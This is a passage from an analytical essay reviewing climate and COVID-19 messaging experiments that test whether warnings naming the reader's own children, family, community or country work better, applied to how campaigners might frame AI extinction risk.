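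### What parents tell pollsters about AI

No poll appears to have reported worry about AI extinction separately for parents and non-parents. Pollsters have asked parents far more about their children's use of AI, and the answers show considerable unease. The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people, about 2,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. According to The Digital Speaker's *60% Fear AI Love More Than Mass Unemployment*, 67 percent of parents felt uneasy about AI romance, but only 15 percent would intervene. Seismic is a non-profit that wants the public to take action on AI, and its report set out to identify the groups closest to doing so. Even so, the gap suggests that many uneasy parents would do nothing, even in their own homes.

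Parents' unease about chatbots also doesn't show how much they fear extinction. When YouGov asked Americans about technology in general, 79 percent were concerned about its effect on children's development and 41 percent about a technology ending the human race. So at least 38 percent were concerned about children's development but not about extinction.

Concern about children and chatbots extends well beyond parents. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans want AI safeguards by a 9 to 1 margin*, more than 89 percent of every age group opposed letting companies offer sexualized chatbots to minors, including 92 percent of the youngest adults, many of whom have no children. We would expect this if the parental care motive is common among non-parents too, and it means that strong concern for children's safety does not show that people are thinking about their own child.

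Parents' unease about chatbots does not make them hostile to AI as a whole. In YouGov's 2026 surveys, parents of under-18s were more likely than other adults to say that parents should let their children use AI tools. In a Common Sense Media (2026) survey of parents and 12- to 17-year-olds, nearly two in three parents expected AI to change the world as dramatically as electricity and the internet did. An extinction warning about "your children" would therefore reach many people who already take AI's power seriously but expect to benefit from it, and who may resist the idea that it could kill their family.

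### Having a child and being reminded of one

The weak effect of parenthood does not show that a message about people's own children would fail. The panels compare people's views before and after they have a child. A test of the message would instead compare parents who read about a danger to their children with parents who read something else. Both groups would already have children, so any effect of becoming a parent would be present in both.

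Having a child also affects people differently from reading a message about the child's safety. New parents have a child to love, less sleep and more bills, but the birth gives them no information about the climate or AI. Parents who read the message learn that something threatens their child, without the added work of a new baby. Someone can love a daughter fiercely and never connect her with AI training until another person does. Eibach and Mock's experiments fit this account, since parents saw more danger than other people only after a reminder that they were parents. An earlier experiment on the risk of asbestos, described by Thomas and colleagues, fits too. Asking people to take the role of a parent made their reactions more negative, but actually having children at home appeared to make no difference.

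A large effect in the panels would not have shown that the message works either. Parents who already thought of their children whenever they thought about the future might have learned nothing from a reminder.

Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether reminding people of their children changes their views on policy, and the early results conflict. In *Valuing the Future*, people who had just thought about their children, or imagined having some, were more willing to pay higher taxes to combat climate change. In *A Comprehensive Test of the Green Parenthood Effect*, reminding people that they were parents made them care more about their legacy but had no effect on their environmental attitudes.

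## Climate experiments on acting for one's own child

Other climate researchers have used stronger prompts than asking people whether they have children. They have had parents spend money while their own child watched, write to a child who would read the letter as an adult, or read a letter that seemed to come from their own son or daughter in 2050. Several of these experiments raised donations or support for climate policy, and campaigners who favour own-children messages can fairly cite them. But most did not compare the participant's own child with a stranger, and the two that did found no reliable difference across their whole samples.

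### Spending money in front of a child

Fornwagner and Hauser (2021), in *Climate Action for (My) Children*, tested whether parents do more for the climate when their own child is watching. In late 2019 and early 2020, they recruited 368 parents in Innsbruck, Austria, who were each out with a child aged 7 to 14. Every parent received 69 euros and watched a short video about trees, carbon dioxide and future generations. They could keep the money or buy up to 46 trees, at 1.50 euros each, for planting on the nearby mountains. The researchers randomly assigned who sat with each parent during the choice. Any unrelated child or adult was an actor introduced as a helper from the community.

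| Who watched | Average number of trees |
|---|---|
| The parent's own child | 39.6 |
| An unrelated child | 38.2 |
| An unrelated adult | 37.1 |
| Nobody | 37.1 |

The averages are in the order Fornwagner and Hauser predicted, but parents watched by their own child averaged only 1.4 more trees than those watched by an unrelated child. If it made no difference whose child was watching, a gap at least that large would still appear in about 42 percent of such experiments. Based on the published standard errors, the difference is about 0.1 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly three trees fewer to five trees more with the parent's own child watching. The larger gap between having one's own child watching and having nobody watching could also be due to chance. It grew from 2.5 to 3.7 trees after adjustment for age, education, employment and other traits, which brought it close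 to the usual threshold for significance.

Two features of the design could have hidden a real effect. The offer was so attractive that two-thirds of the parents bought all 46 trees and could not have bought more. Every parent had also come with their own child, who played games outside the booth when somebody else or nobody was watching. A parent who had just left a nine-year-old outside was probably already thinking about the child.

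The results for smaller groups are more striking but harder to trust. Among the 312 parents who had finished upper secondary school, those watched by their own child bought reliably more trees than those watched by an unrelated child. Among the 51 who had not, parents bought about 36 trees in front of an unrelated child and 24 in front of their own. This group had only about 13 parents in each condition, so a few unusually generous people could have produced the gap.

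Climate-sceptical parents also responded most to unrelated children, while parents convinced by climate science responded only to their own. Fornwagner and Hauser suggest that sceptics may expect their own children to share their views, or to judge them less harshly. If the pattern is real, a sceptic's own child may not be the best way for campaigners to reach them. But parents were counted as sceptical unless they said that warming is happening, that humans are the main cause and that most scientists agree it is happening. This definition covered 41 percent of the parents, many of whom may have had only mild doubts. Parents also answered these questions after choosing their trees, so the choice, or the person watching it, could have affected whether they were counted as sceptical.

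Being watched by a child is also different from reading about one. A parent who keeps 69 euros in front of their ten-year-old may have to explain that choice to the child later, which gives them a reason to be generous even if they think the climate poses no danger to the child. A leaflet about AI doesn't give parents this reason, because no child is watching them. Fornwagner and Hauser wonder whether people would vote differently with their children beside them in the polling booth, which is closer to their experiment than any written warning.

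In *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents* (2019), Lawson and colleagues found that parents became more concerned when their children studied climate change at school, and that fathers and conservatives changed most. A child has a parent's trust and can return to the subject for weeks, so the study is stronger evidence for the value of a good messenger than for the value of describing a danger to the child.

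### Writing for people who come later

Experiments with letters to the future grew out of research on the legacy motive. In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) asked about half of 312 Americans to write a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The essay took six and a half minutes on average. The rest wrote nothing. Everyone then answered questions about climate change and decided how much of a $10 bonus to give to an environmental charity if they won it in a lottery.

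Essay writers gave an average of $3.34 and the others $2.31, a difference of $1.03, or 0.34 SD (confidence interval about $0.35 to $1.70). Essay writers also held greener beliefs, by 0.23 SD, and intended to do more for the climate over the next month, by 0.36 SD. These are respectable effects for a few minutes of writing.

However, the essay task was not specifically about children. Participants had to think about things such as the skills or knowledge they would teach others, which people without children could do as easily as parents. The comparison group also wrote no essay, and spending six minutes describing one's better qualities might make anybody more generous, even without thinking about future generations. Zaval and colleagues checked for this by measuring the legacy motive at the end of the survey. The motive was stronger among the essay writers, but there was only weak evidence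 that this accounted for their larger donations.

In follow-up experiments, Zaval and colleagues found signs that thinking about one's legacy changes behaviour only where people feel some personal control over the outcome. One person can plant a tree or insulate a loft but can't stop an AI training run, so an essay about one's legacy might do less for AI policy.

Conservation News describes an experiment in which Trisha Shrum, then a doctoral student in behavioural and environmental economics, recruited nearly 2,000 people from all 50 American states. Some wrote a letter to a family member in the future about the risks of climate change, some wrote an essay about those risks, and a comparison group wrote about their daily routine. They could then donate part of a $20 bonus they might receive to a tree-planting project. Independent on Saturday's *How writing letters can inspire climate action*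 (2025) reports an 11 percent increase in donations.

People who wrote the letter or the essay donated more than people who described their routine. The essay wasn't addressed to a relative, so thinking about climate risk for several minutes may have been enough to increase donations. Still, some evidence suggests that the reader mattered. Independent on Saturday reports that grandparents who wrote to a grandchild gave 44 percent more than people who wrote to an unspecified family member. According to Grist, parents and grandparents gave more after the exercise than everyone else, including aunts and uncles. Relatedness can't explain why grandparents gave more than aunts, because grandchildren and nieces are equally close relatives by Hamilton's measure. Grandparents may feel closer to the child, but they also tend to be older and have more savings.

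Shrum has a stake in the method, since she co-founded DearTomorrow, a project that collects and exhibits letters of this kind. She also co-wrote, with three others, the experiment that best supports letters to one's own child, *A letter to future generations* (Syropoulos, Markowitz and colleagues, 2023). Its 661 participants wrote a letter to their own future child, wrote an essay about climate change or did neither. Only the letter strengthened the legacy motive and raised donations.

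That result conflicts with Shrum's, in which the essay worked too. A letter can beat the comparison group while an essay narrowly fails to, even when the two hardly differ, so the result does not prove that a letter to one's child is better than an essay. Besides having a different reader, the letter is personal, is addressed to somebody, and gives the writer a reason to explain what they have done. A letter to a neighbour's child would share these features, so comparing the two letters would show how much of the effect depends on kinship.

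Ezra Markowitz worked on both the legacy essay and the letter to a future child, and he and Stylianos Syropoulos also designed the letter for the much larger test that followed. Researchers often develop a promising method over several papers, so this overlap isn't suspicious, but it makes results from large groups of outside researchers more valuable than another success from the same circle.

### Letters in competition with other methods

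Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The comparison group read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*. One of the 11 methods asked participants to write a letter to a child. The instructions began, "Please think of a child that is currently less than 5 years old". Participants then imagined this child finding the letter at age 30, in about 2055. In it, they were to describe what they had done and still wanted to do to leave a healthy planet, and how they hoped future generations would remember them.

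The instruction's wording is "a child", and elsewhere the paper describes the reader as "socially close", so participants could choose a son or granddaughter, but also a friend's toddler. Many presumably had no child under five. The experiment therefore can't show the effect of writing to one's own child, although researchers and journalists could easily cite it as if it did.

The letter raised support for climate policy by 2.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the true effect probably lies between 2.0 and 3.2 points (94 percent credible interval). This was the largest gain among the 11 methods. The letter also worked on people with almost any prior view of climate change, including many sceptics. Average support across the study was about 72, so the gain is small. But it comes from a very large and varied sample, and Vlasceanu and colleagues report that the best methods had much stronger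 effects on belief and policy support in the United States and similar countries.

The same letter did best at raising policy support but reduced tree planting. At the end of the survey, participants could plant up to eight real trees by searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one. Each completed page paid for a tree. None of the 11 methods increased the number of pages people finished, and people who had written the letter finished fewer than people who had read Dickens. They may have run out of patience, because the methods that reduced tree planting were also those that took longest.

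A gloomy account of climate disaster raised the share of people willing to post climate information on social media by 12 percentage points, more than any other method. But it reduced support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. An AI extinction warning is at least as gloomy, and its audience includes many people who doubt the danger, so it could spread widely online and still lose support among the people it most needs to persuade.

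*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 strategies on 7,624 American adults. Of these, 391 wrote a letter to "a child or teenager they personally knew", who would supposedly receive it in 2050. Again, the writer didn't have to be the child's parent, or even a relative. The comparison group went straight to the questions.

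The letter had a positive effect on every main outcome in Sinclair and colleagues' study. People who wrote it intended to do more for the climate, thought such actions would achieve more and were more willing to share articles and petitions. They also reported more anger, hope and determination. However, these are intentions rather than actions, and the main outcomes did not include support for laws. The researchers also excluded people who denied climate change or its human causes.

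Asking people to imagine themselves living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented raised their intentions to act slightly more than writing the letter to a child did. Intentions rose less in another group, which imagined a fictional character in the same future. Sinclair and colleagues did not ask anybody to imagine their own child there, which would have been the most useful addition for anyone deciding whether to warn listeners about themselves or about their children. Neither imagining oneself in that future nor writing the letter made climate change feel closer, so the usual explanation, psychological distance, does not seem to account for either effect.

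### A letter from the reader's own child

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, came closest to a fair test of the own-children framing. They recruited American parents with a child aged 15 or under and preregistered their main hypotheses. They randomly assigned each parent to receive a factual report about life in 2050, a letter about the same things from an unnamed person living then, or a letter from their own child as an adult. All three described one future in which the public had backed a package of climate policies and another in which it had rejected them.

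For the child's letter, parents gave their child's name, age, gender and location and chose a picture to represent the child as an adult. An AI model then added these details to the text. The child's and stranger's letters differ in little besides who is writing, as a test of the framing requires. In the published example, Pat, now 35 and living in Boston, writes to "dad" about the view from the apartment window, and the stranger describes nearly the same view in nearly the same words. The endings differ a little more. In the bad future, dirty air meant that Pat's wedding had to take place indoors, while the stranger writes that community gatherings have moved indoors.

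Parents then rated their support for the package on a seven-point scale and decided whether to keep a $0.50 bonus or give it to a tree-planting charity. They also reported their feelings and how likely they thought each future was. The table shows the results for the 1,654 parents in the main analysis.

| | Factual report | Stranger's letter | Own child's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy package (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.73 |
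| Gave away the bonus | 46% | 50% | 51% |
| Empathy with people living in 2050 | 5.28 | 5.90 | 5.81 |
| The good future is likely (1–7) | 4.70 | 4.29 | 4.40 |
| The bad future is likely (1–7) | 4.98 | 5.16 | 5.08 |

Both letters raised empathy with people living in 2050, the stranger's by 0.63 points and the child's by 0.54, but neither raised policy support. Compared with the report, support changed by −0.01 points after the stranger's letter and by −0.05 after the child's. The confidence interval for the child's letter runs from −0.25 to 0.14 points, which makes a gain of more than about 0.08 SD unlikely. The letters also did not raise support for any of eight separate measures, from a tax on coal to cuts in military spending.

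The child's letter did no better than the stranger's on either main outcome. In one group 50.6 percent of parents donated, compared with 50.0 percent in the other. The difference in policy support, estimated from the published averages, was about −0.03 SD, with an interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.10. A letter from the parent's own child may still have a small advantage, but not the large one that campaigners might expect from such a personal message.

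Powdthavee and colleagues had expected the child's letter to work better, partly because of the Innsbruck experiment. In their introduction, they cite it as showing that parents invested "substantially more" when their own child was watching than when a stranger's child was. The gap in Innsbruck was small and uncertain, so it supported their expectation much less than that description suggests.

The results for donations are less clearly negative than those for policy. Parents who read the child's letter were 4 percentage points more likely to donate than those who read the report (interval −2 to 10), which amounts to about 9 percent more donors. Shrum's writing tasks raised donations by a reported 11 percent, measured in dollars rather than donors. The effects may therefore be similar in size, and the studies may differ mainly in whether their samples were large enough to detect them. The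 stranger's letter produced almost the same rise as the child's, so the rise still can't be attributed to the child in particular.

The child's letter raised empathy without raising support, which suggests that moving people may not win their votes. Parents who felt more empathy also supported the package more, by 0.52 points for each extra point of empathy. If empathy caused that support, the child's letter should have added nearly 0.3 points. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that something else about the letters may have cancelled the gain. A simpler explanation is that people who already care about the climate both sympathise with its future victims and favour climate policy, so briefly raising their sympathy would not change their support.

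The survey asked about empathy with people in 2050, not about love or fear for the parent's own child, so it may have missed the feeling that the child's letter was most likely to evoke. But parents also reported no more fear, guilt or motivation to act after either letter. They rated the realism of their child's letter at 4.55 out of 7, so it may have seemed impersonal even though it was about their own child.

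Both letters also made the good future seem less likely, the stranger's by 0.42 points and the child's by 0.30. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. They suggest that showing people two contrasting futures may have made the better one harder to believe. But the factual report described the same two futures, so the contrast cannot fully explain the effect. Perhaps a list of falling emissions and better buses is easier to believe than a cheerful letter about butterflies in a former dustbowl. A vivid AI warning could likewise make parents doubt that governments will agree to a halt.

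The study's main weakness is that it excluded 768 of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks because they did not open both scenarios. The researchers had announced this rule in advance, reasoning that nobody can respond to a message they haven't read. But it left 659 parents in the report group, 515 in the stranger's letter group and 480 in the child's. If each group started with about 807 parents, roughly 82, 64 and 59 percent remained. Because the groups lost different shares of their parents, random assignment no longer ensures that they are comparable.

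A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. About a quarter of the parents who read the whole report would presumably have stopped early if they had received the child's letter instead. Suppose these less patient parents supported the policies half a point less than the others. They would lower the report group's average by about 0.14 points and inflate the letter's estimated effect by the same amount, so its true effect would be about −0.19 rather than −0.05. If they supported the policies half a point more, perhaps because the most worried parents found the letter too painful to finish, the true effect would be about +0.09, so the letter would not be a strong message in either case.

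The remaining groups were similar in politics, education and income, which is reassuring, but they may have differed in traits the survey did not measure. The comparison between the two letters is more reliable than either comparison with the report, because nearly equal numbers of parents stayed in both letter groups. It is also the most direct test of whether it helps to make the victim the reader's own child.

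### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What participants did | Comparison group | Own child against a stranger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fornwagner and Hauser | Bought trees while someone watched | Bought trees unwatched | Yes |
| Zaval and colleagues | Wrote about their legacy | Wrote nothing | No |
| Shrum | Wrote to a relative, or wrote an essay | Wrote about their day | No |
| Syropoulos and colleagues | Wrote to their own future child, or wrote an essay | Did neither | No |
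| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Wrote to a young child | Read Dickens | No |
| Sinclair and colleagues | Wrote to a child they knew | Did nothing | No |
| Powdthavee and colleagues | Read a letter from their child or a stranger | Read a report on the same futures | Yes |

The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the disagreement. In the successful letter experiments, the comparison group had spent the preceding minutes on Dickens, their daily routine or nothing. A letter could outperform these simply by making people think about climate change before they answered questions about it. In the study by Powdthavee and colleagues, everyone read about the climate in 2050, and the child's letter had no detectable effect beyond that of a plain account of the same facts. All three texts may have raised support by similar amounts, so the letter might still have had an effect compared with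 reading nothing about climate change.

Writing probably matters too. People who write to a child have to find their own reasons for acting, and most of the instructions asked them to list what they had done or would do. Having just told a five-year-old about their efforts, they may feel uncomfortable saying in a survey that they oppose a carbon tax. Readers haven't made that commitment. Participants also did part of the writing in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments, where personal stories about satellites moved opinion a good deal. No one seems to have randomly assigned some parents to write to their child and others to read a letter from their child, so we can only guess how much of the difference comes from the writing.

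If the guess is right, slogans are less likely to work, because a campaign can print "AI could kill your children" on a million leaflets but can't get a million people to write a hundred words each. Organisers could use letter-writing at a public meeting or in a parents' group, where people have already agreed to spend an evening. For advertisements, speeches and newspaper articles, the experiment in which parents only read is the better guide.

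The evidence that kinship itself matters is much weaker than the positive results suggest. In the two experiments that compared the participant's own child with a stranger, the own-child advantage was about 0.1 SD for trees and −0.03 SD for policy support, and both estimates are compatible with zero. Most of the benefit that campaigners attribute to "your child" may come from describing any specific person whose life readers can picture. Or it may come from explaining the problem at all, since the factual report produced as much policy support as either letter.

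Both comparisons, however, were between the participant's own child and one other person, not humanity. The closest to a humanity framing was the factual report, which covered global temperatures, coastal cities and power cuts without mentioning any individual. It produced about as much policy support as the letters but less empathy. Nobody dies in the report or the letters. Pat endures smog, heat and an indoor wedding, and parents might respond very differently to a text in which Pat dies before the age of 35.

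American parents had also been hearing about climate change for decades, and those in the study already supported the package at 5.8 out of 7. Opinions on specific limits to AI training are less settled, so either framing could change them more. That alone is no reason to expect the child framing to do better against the other framing on AI than on climate.

The letter format doesn't carry over easily to extinction. A grown-up child can write home from a hot and smoky 2050, but no one can write from a future in which everyone is dead. A letter to a child who will open it in 2055 assumes that the child is alive to read it. Parents could write about what they did when AI companies were building dangerous systems and people managed to stop them. Writing such a letter might well make parents more willing to act, but it would describe a future in which their child survived.

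## Pandemic experiments that named the self, the family, the community or the country

In spring 2020, health officials needed millions of people to cover their faces and stay at home. They had to choose whether to present the new coronavirus as a threat to the reader, the reader's family or the whole country. Several research teams tested this choice with messages that described the same virus but varied who was in danger. The climate experiments had compared a participant's own child with one stranger and found no reliable difference. The pandemic experiments instead compared people close to the reader with larger groups. They only approximate a test of "your children" against "all of humanity", because their messages mentioned "your family" or "your loved ones" and none described a threat to all of humanity.

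### Four circles in one experiment

Capraro and Barcelo (2020), in *The effect of messaging and gender on intentions to wear a face covering*, compared more ways of naming who was at risk than most studies did. On 28 April and 4 May 2020, they recruited 2,459 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each of them one of five messages. All five began with the news that parts of the United States would soon relax their stay-at-home rules. The baseline message ended there. Each of the other four continued with a warning that there was still no cure and that the virus "remains a serious threat to" you, your family, your community or the US, and ended with advice to keep the same people safe by wearing a face covering and keeping a distance from others.

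Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly they intended to cover their faces in three situations, such as whenever they left home. After adjustment for age, politics and other traits, people who had read about their community gave ratings 0.4 points (roughly 0.15 SD) higher than people who had read the baseline message. None of the other three messages reliably produced higher ratings than the baseline.

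The family message did no better than the country message and may have done slightly worse than the community message. If the family and community messages worked equally well, a gap at least as large as the observed one would still appear in about 6 or 7 percent of such experiments. Adjusting for participants' traits made the gap less certain.

Even the evidence for the community message is weaker than it looks. Five messages can be paired in ten ways, and if all five worked equally well, about one experiment in seven would still produce at least one gap as unlikely as the one between community and baseline. Capraro and Barcelo also ran the second session because the first had been inconclusive, then analysed the two together, which makes a false positive more likely. The baseline message didn't advise people about masks or mention a continuing danger, so any warning might have produced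 part of the 0.4-point gap. Comparisons among the four warnings avoid this last problem, and none showed a reliable difference.

In an unplanned analysis, Capraro and Barcelo found that the community message raised intentions by about 0.7 points among right-leaning participants and 0.1 among left-leaning ones. That would interest anyone trying to warn American conservatives about AI. But only about 140 right-leaning people read each message, so the result needs to be replicated.

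### Don't get it, or don't spread it

Capraro and Barcelo were extending *Don't get it or don't spread it* (Jordan, Yoeli and Rand, 2021), which compared appeals to protect oneself with appeals to protect other people. Jordan, Yoeli and Rand ran their first two studies on 14 and 16 March 2020, when the United States had fewer than 2,000 confirmed cases. Participants read several paragraphs about the virus and then looked at a flier. The text and flier presented the virus as a threat to "you" for some participants, to "your community" for others, and to both for a third group. Everyone rated, from 0 to 100, their intention to take 11 precautions, such as washing their hands more often.

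In the first study, ratings averaged 76.4 among people who read nothing, 79.2 after the personal message, 79.8 after the combined one and 81.9 after the community one. Across the 2,176 people in the two studies, ratings were 2.6 points, or 0.16 SD, higher after the community message than after the personal one (confidence interval about 0.8 to 4.3 points).

A month later the advantage had gone. Between 17 and 30 April, when confirmed American cases had passed half a million, Jordan and colleagues tested updated versions on another 3,985 people, who rated their intentions both before and after reading. Ratings rose by 3.6 points with the personal message, 3.3 with the community message and 3.0 with the combined one. Some of that rise may come from answering the same questions twice, which the study can't rule out because every group read a message. The comparison between messages is still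 very precise, because the researchers could adjust for each person's first rating. The community message did 0.1 points worse than the personal one, with an interval from about −0.7 to 0.4, so any true difference was probably smaller than 0.04 SD.

Jordan and colleagues could not say why the result changed, but they suggest that people may have come to think about the virus differently as it spread. The researchers had also rewritten the messages and replaced most of the precautions, adding masks and regular testing, so those changes might explain the result rather than the passage of time. Either way, a campaign that adopted the community message on good evidence in mid-March might have lost its advantage by mid-April. Public opinion on AI has also changed quickly in 2026, and a comparison of the two framings made before September's alarm could be just as out of date.

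None of the messages reliably changed how much of a threat participants thought the virus posed to themselves or their communities. So in March, the community message raised people's intentions to take precautions without making them feel their community was in greater danger. Jordan and colleagues think it may have made precautions seem more important for preventing harm. If so, "your children" might also work without making AI seem more frightening, and a researcher who measured only fear could miss the effect.

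Miyajima and Murakami (2021), in *Self-Interested Framed and Prosocially Framed Messaging Can Equally Promote COVID-19 Prevention Intention*, repeated the experiment in Japan and added a message about the reader's family. All their messages raised intentions compared with no message, and none did so more than another. One reason for such small differences may be that readers already have both motives in mind, whichever one the message mentions. *Testing persuasive messaging to encourage COVID-19 risk reduction* cites a survey in North America and Europe in which more than 80 percent of people said they kept their distance to protect both themselves and others. Similarly, most parents who hear that AI could kill everyone presumably realize that this includes their children.

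The combined messages most closely resemble an AI warning that mentions "your children, along with everyone else". In the March and April studies, adding "you" to "your community" brought no benefit. Combining the two appeals looked more useful in December 2020, when Jordan and colleagues worked with COVID Act Now, a website that published pandemic statistics, to promote contact-tracing apps to its 152,556 newsletter subscribers. Among people who opened the email, 6.3 percent clicked the link after reading that an app would help them get treatment sooner, 6.6 percent after reading that it would stop them infecting others, and 7.3 percent after reading both. But the website divided subscribers by the first letter of their surname and sent each version on a different day in a different newsletter. Any of these differences could explain a gap of one percentage point.

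### From plans to behaviour

Most pandemic experiments measured only what people intended to do. *Promoting social distancing in a pandemic* (Falco and Zaccagni, 2021) also followed up to ask people what they had done. Between 25 March and 7 April 2020, Statistics Denmark, the national statistical office, invited 29,756 residents to take a survey. Some first saw a reminder to "stay home as much as possible" with one of four reasons: if you went out, you might get serious respiratory problems, infect your loved ones, infect others or help to overload the Danish health system. Half the people in each of these groups instead read about the benefit of staying in, but the change in wording made little difference. Another group saw the reminder without a reason, and a comparison group saw no reminder.

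Everyone said how long they planned to spend away from home the next day. In a second survey, they reported how long they had spent away from home the day before. Falco and Zaccagni counted people as staying home only if they never left their own property. The table shows the results for the 5,310 people in the main analysis, with each reminder's effect in percentage points.

| Reminder | Planned to stay home | Stayed home |
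|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 14.6% |
| You | +4.4 | +2.9 |
| Your loved ones | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| Others | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| The country | +2.5 | +3.0 |
| No reason given | +2.5 | +3.2 |

Only the "you" and "loved ones" reminders reliably changed people's plans, raising the share who intended to stay home by nearly half. This is the best survey evidence that naming a close circle works better than naming a wide one. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the lead of "loved ones" over "others", but could explain its smaller lead over "the country".

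Reminders that named close circles had no such lead in what people later did. No reminder reliably increased staying at home, and the estimated effects were slightly higher for the reminders that named the country or gave no reason than for the one that named family. Falco and Zaccagni conclude that better intentions largely failed to become better behaviour, but this is less certain than they suggest, because the true effect of the family reminder on behaviour could lie anywhere from about −1.5 to 6 points. That range includes both zero and the full 4.4-point rise in plans. More than half of the people who completed the first survey are also missing from the analysis, mostly because they did not answer the second, although dropout was similar across the reminders.

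One group, people in poor health, does seem to have changed its behaviour. Among these 603 people, the version about infecting loved ones raised the share who stayed home by 17 percentage points, from about 20 percent. However, only about 60 of them read that version, and the version about protecting loved ones had a much smaller effect, so the result could easily be due to chance.

The Danish reminders also differed in more than whom they named. The family reminder opened with "Think of your loved ones", while the others had no such instruction. The reminder about the country described crowded hospitals but didn't mention anyone falling ill. Its effect on plans may therefore have been weaker because an overloaded health system is a less vivid harm than a sick relative, not because people care little about their country.

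### Advertisements on Facebook

Banker and Park (2020), in *Evaluating prosocial COVID-19 messaging frames*, measured immediate behavior, though only clicks on an advertisement. On 21 and 22 March 2020, Facebook showed 25,580 American users one of three advertisements that linked to official health advice and differed by only a few words.

| Advertisement | Users who saw it | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
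| "Protect yourself" | 8,794 | 4.33% |
| "Protect your loved ones" | 8,618 | 4.51% |
| "Protect your community" | 8,168 | 3.16% |

Messages that named loved ones did as well as those that named the self, and both did much better than those that named the community. If the wording caused the difference, about 43 percent more users would have clicked had they all seen the loved-ones version instead of the community one.

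That assumption is doubtful. Braun and Schwartz explain in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (2024) that advertising platforms show different advertisements to different mixes of users, even during a test, because their software looks for the people most likely to respond to each one. Researchers cannot see how the audiences differ. Perhaps Facebook showed "Protect your loved ones" to people who click on more advertisements of every kind. This may not matter to an organisation that plans to advertise on the same platform, because the platform will also choose an audience to suit the wording there. But the result is poor evidence about which words to use in a speech or a newspaper article.

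The largest vaccine-message experiment with a family version raises the same problem. In *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19 vaccination*, Çat, Chang and colleagues (2024) reached 14.9 million users of Meta, Facebook's parent company, in Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Taiwan, Turkey and the United States between October 2021 and January 2022. Some users saw "Protect lives in your family", "Protect lives in your community" or "Protect your life" above a link to their government's vaccination page. A comparison group saw the same picture and link without a slogan. To limit the bias, the team told Meta to show the advertisements to as many people as possible rather than to those likely to click, and a later check found little sign of it.

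Çat and colleagues predicted that the family slogan would work best across countries. It beat the advertisement with no slogan in Taiwan and Turkey but made no reliable difference in the other four countries. In Taiwan it drew more clicks than any other version, but advertisements that mentioned medical scientists, German vaccines and American vaccines also succeeded, so Taiwanese users may have responded to many kinds of encouragement. The Turkish result is less certain, because a gap that large would appear by chance about 4 percent of the time and the team tested many slogans in six countries.

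In the United States, the slogans about the reader's life and the reader's community both drew fewer clicks than no slogan, while the family slogan drew about as many. Together with Banker and Park's result, this is some evidence that "your family" is a safer phrase than "your community" in American advertisements, but not that it persuades anybody. Clicks were very rare, between 18 and 192 for every 100,000 times an advertisement appeared.

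### One vulnerable person or many infections

Messages about the family and the country differ in how many people they cover, as well as in how close those people are to the reader. An Irish experiment varied the number without mentioning the reader's family. In *Motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Lunn, Timmons and colleagues, 2020), 500 adults each looked at one of three posters in the last week of March 2020. The first was an official design with cartoon figures standing two metres apart. The second used photographs of people who unknowingly passed the virus to one vulnerable person, such as somebody with asthma. The third showed similar people starting chains of infection that reached many others.

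Participants then said how likely they were to visit friends and relatives or meet them outdoors. After seeing the official poster, 56 percent gave the most cautious answers possible, compared with 63 percent after the one about a vulnerable person and 66 percent after the one about many infections. Together, the two new posters did better than the official one by slightly more than chance would readily explain, but they also had photographs and more text, and people looked at them for longer. The 3-point gap between the two new posters could easily be chance. With about 167 people per poster, a real advantage of several points for either could have gone unnoticed.

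Participants rated the official poster as more effective and more memorable than the new ones, although the experiment found it less effective. Lunn and colleagues suspect that the new posters worked partly by making people uncomfortable, and they warn that focus groups may reject such messages. Parents might likewise say that they dislike a warning about their own child's death and still be moved by it, so a campaign may not be able to identify the most effective wording by asking people which they find persuasive.

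### The results together

| Study | Who the messages mentioned | Outcome | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capraro and Barcelo | You, family, community, country | Plan to wear a mask | Community, but only against the baseline |
| Jordan and colleagues, March | You, community, both | Planned precautions | Community over you |
| Jordan and colleagues, April | You, community, both | Planned precautions | None |
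| Miyajima and Murakami | You, family, others, you and others | Planned precautions | None |
| Falco and Zaccagni, first survey | You, loved ones, others, country | Plan to stay home | You and loved ones |
| Falco and Zaccagni, second survey | You, loved ones, others, country | Stayed home | None |
| Banker and Park | You, loved ones, community | Clicks for health advice | You and loved ones |
| Çat and colleagues | You, family, community | Clicks for vaccination | Family in Taiwan and Turkey, against no slogan |
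| Lunn and colleagues | One vulnerable person, many people | Planned caution | Neither over the other |

Messages naming the community did best in American surveys and worst in American advertisements. Jordan and colleagues found the community message ahead of the self message on 16 March, and Banker and Park found it well behind five days later, so the state of the pandemic is unlikely to explain the reversal. People may want to look public-spirited when they answer a researcher's questions, but they have nobody to impress when they scroll through Facebook alone. Banker and Park point out that people saw their advertisements in private, and that earlier research on charity appeals found that privacy can change which message works. If this is the reason, surveys will tend to overstate how well a humanity framing of AI risk works. But the Danes also answered a survey, and their plans favoured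 the family message.

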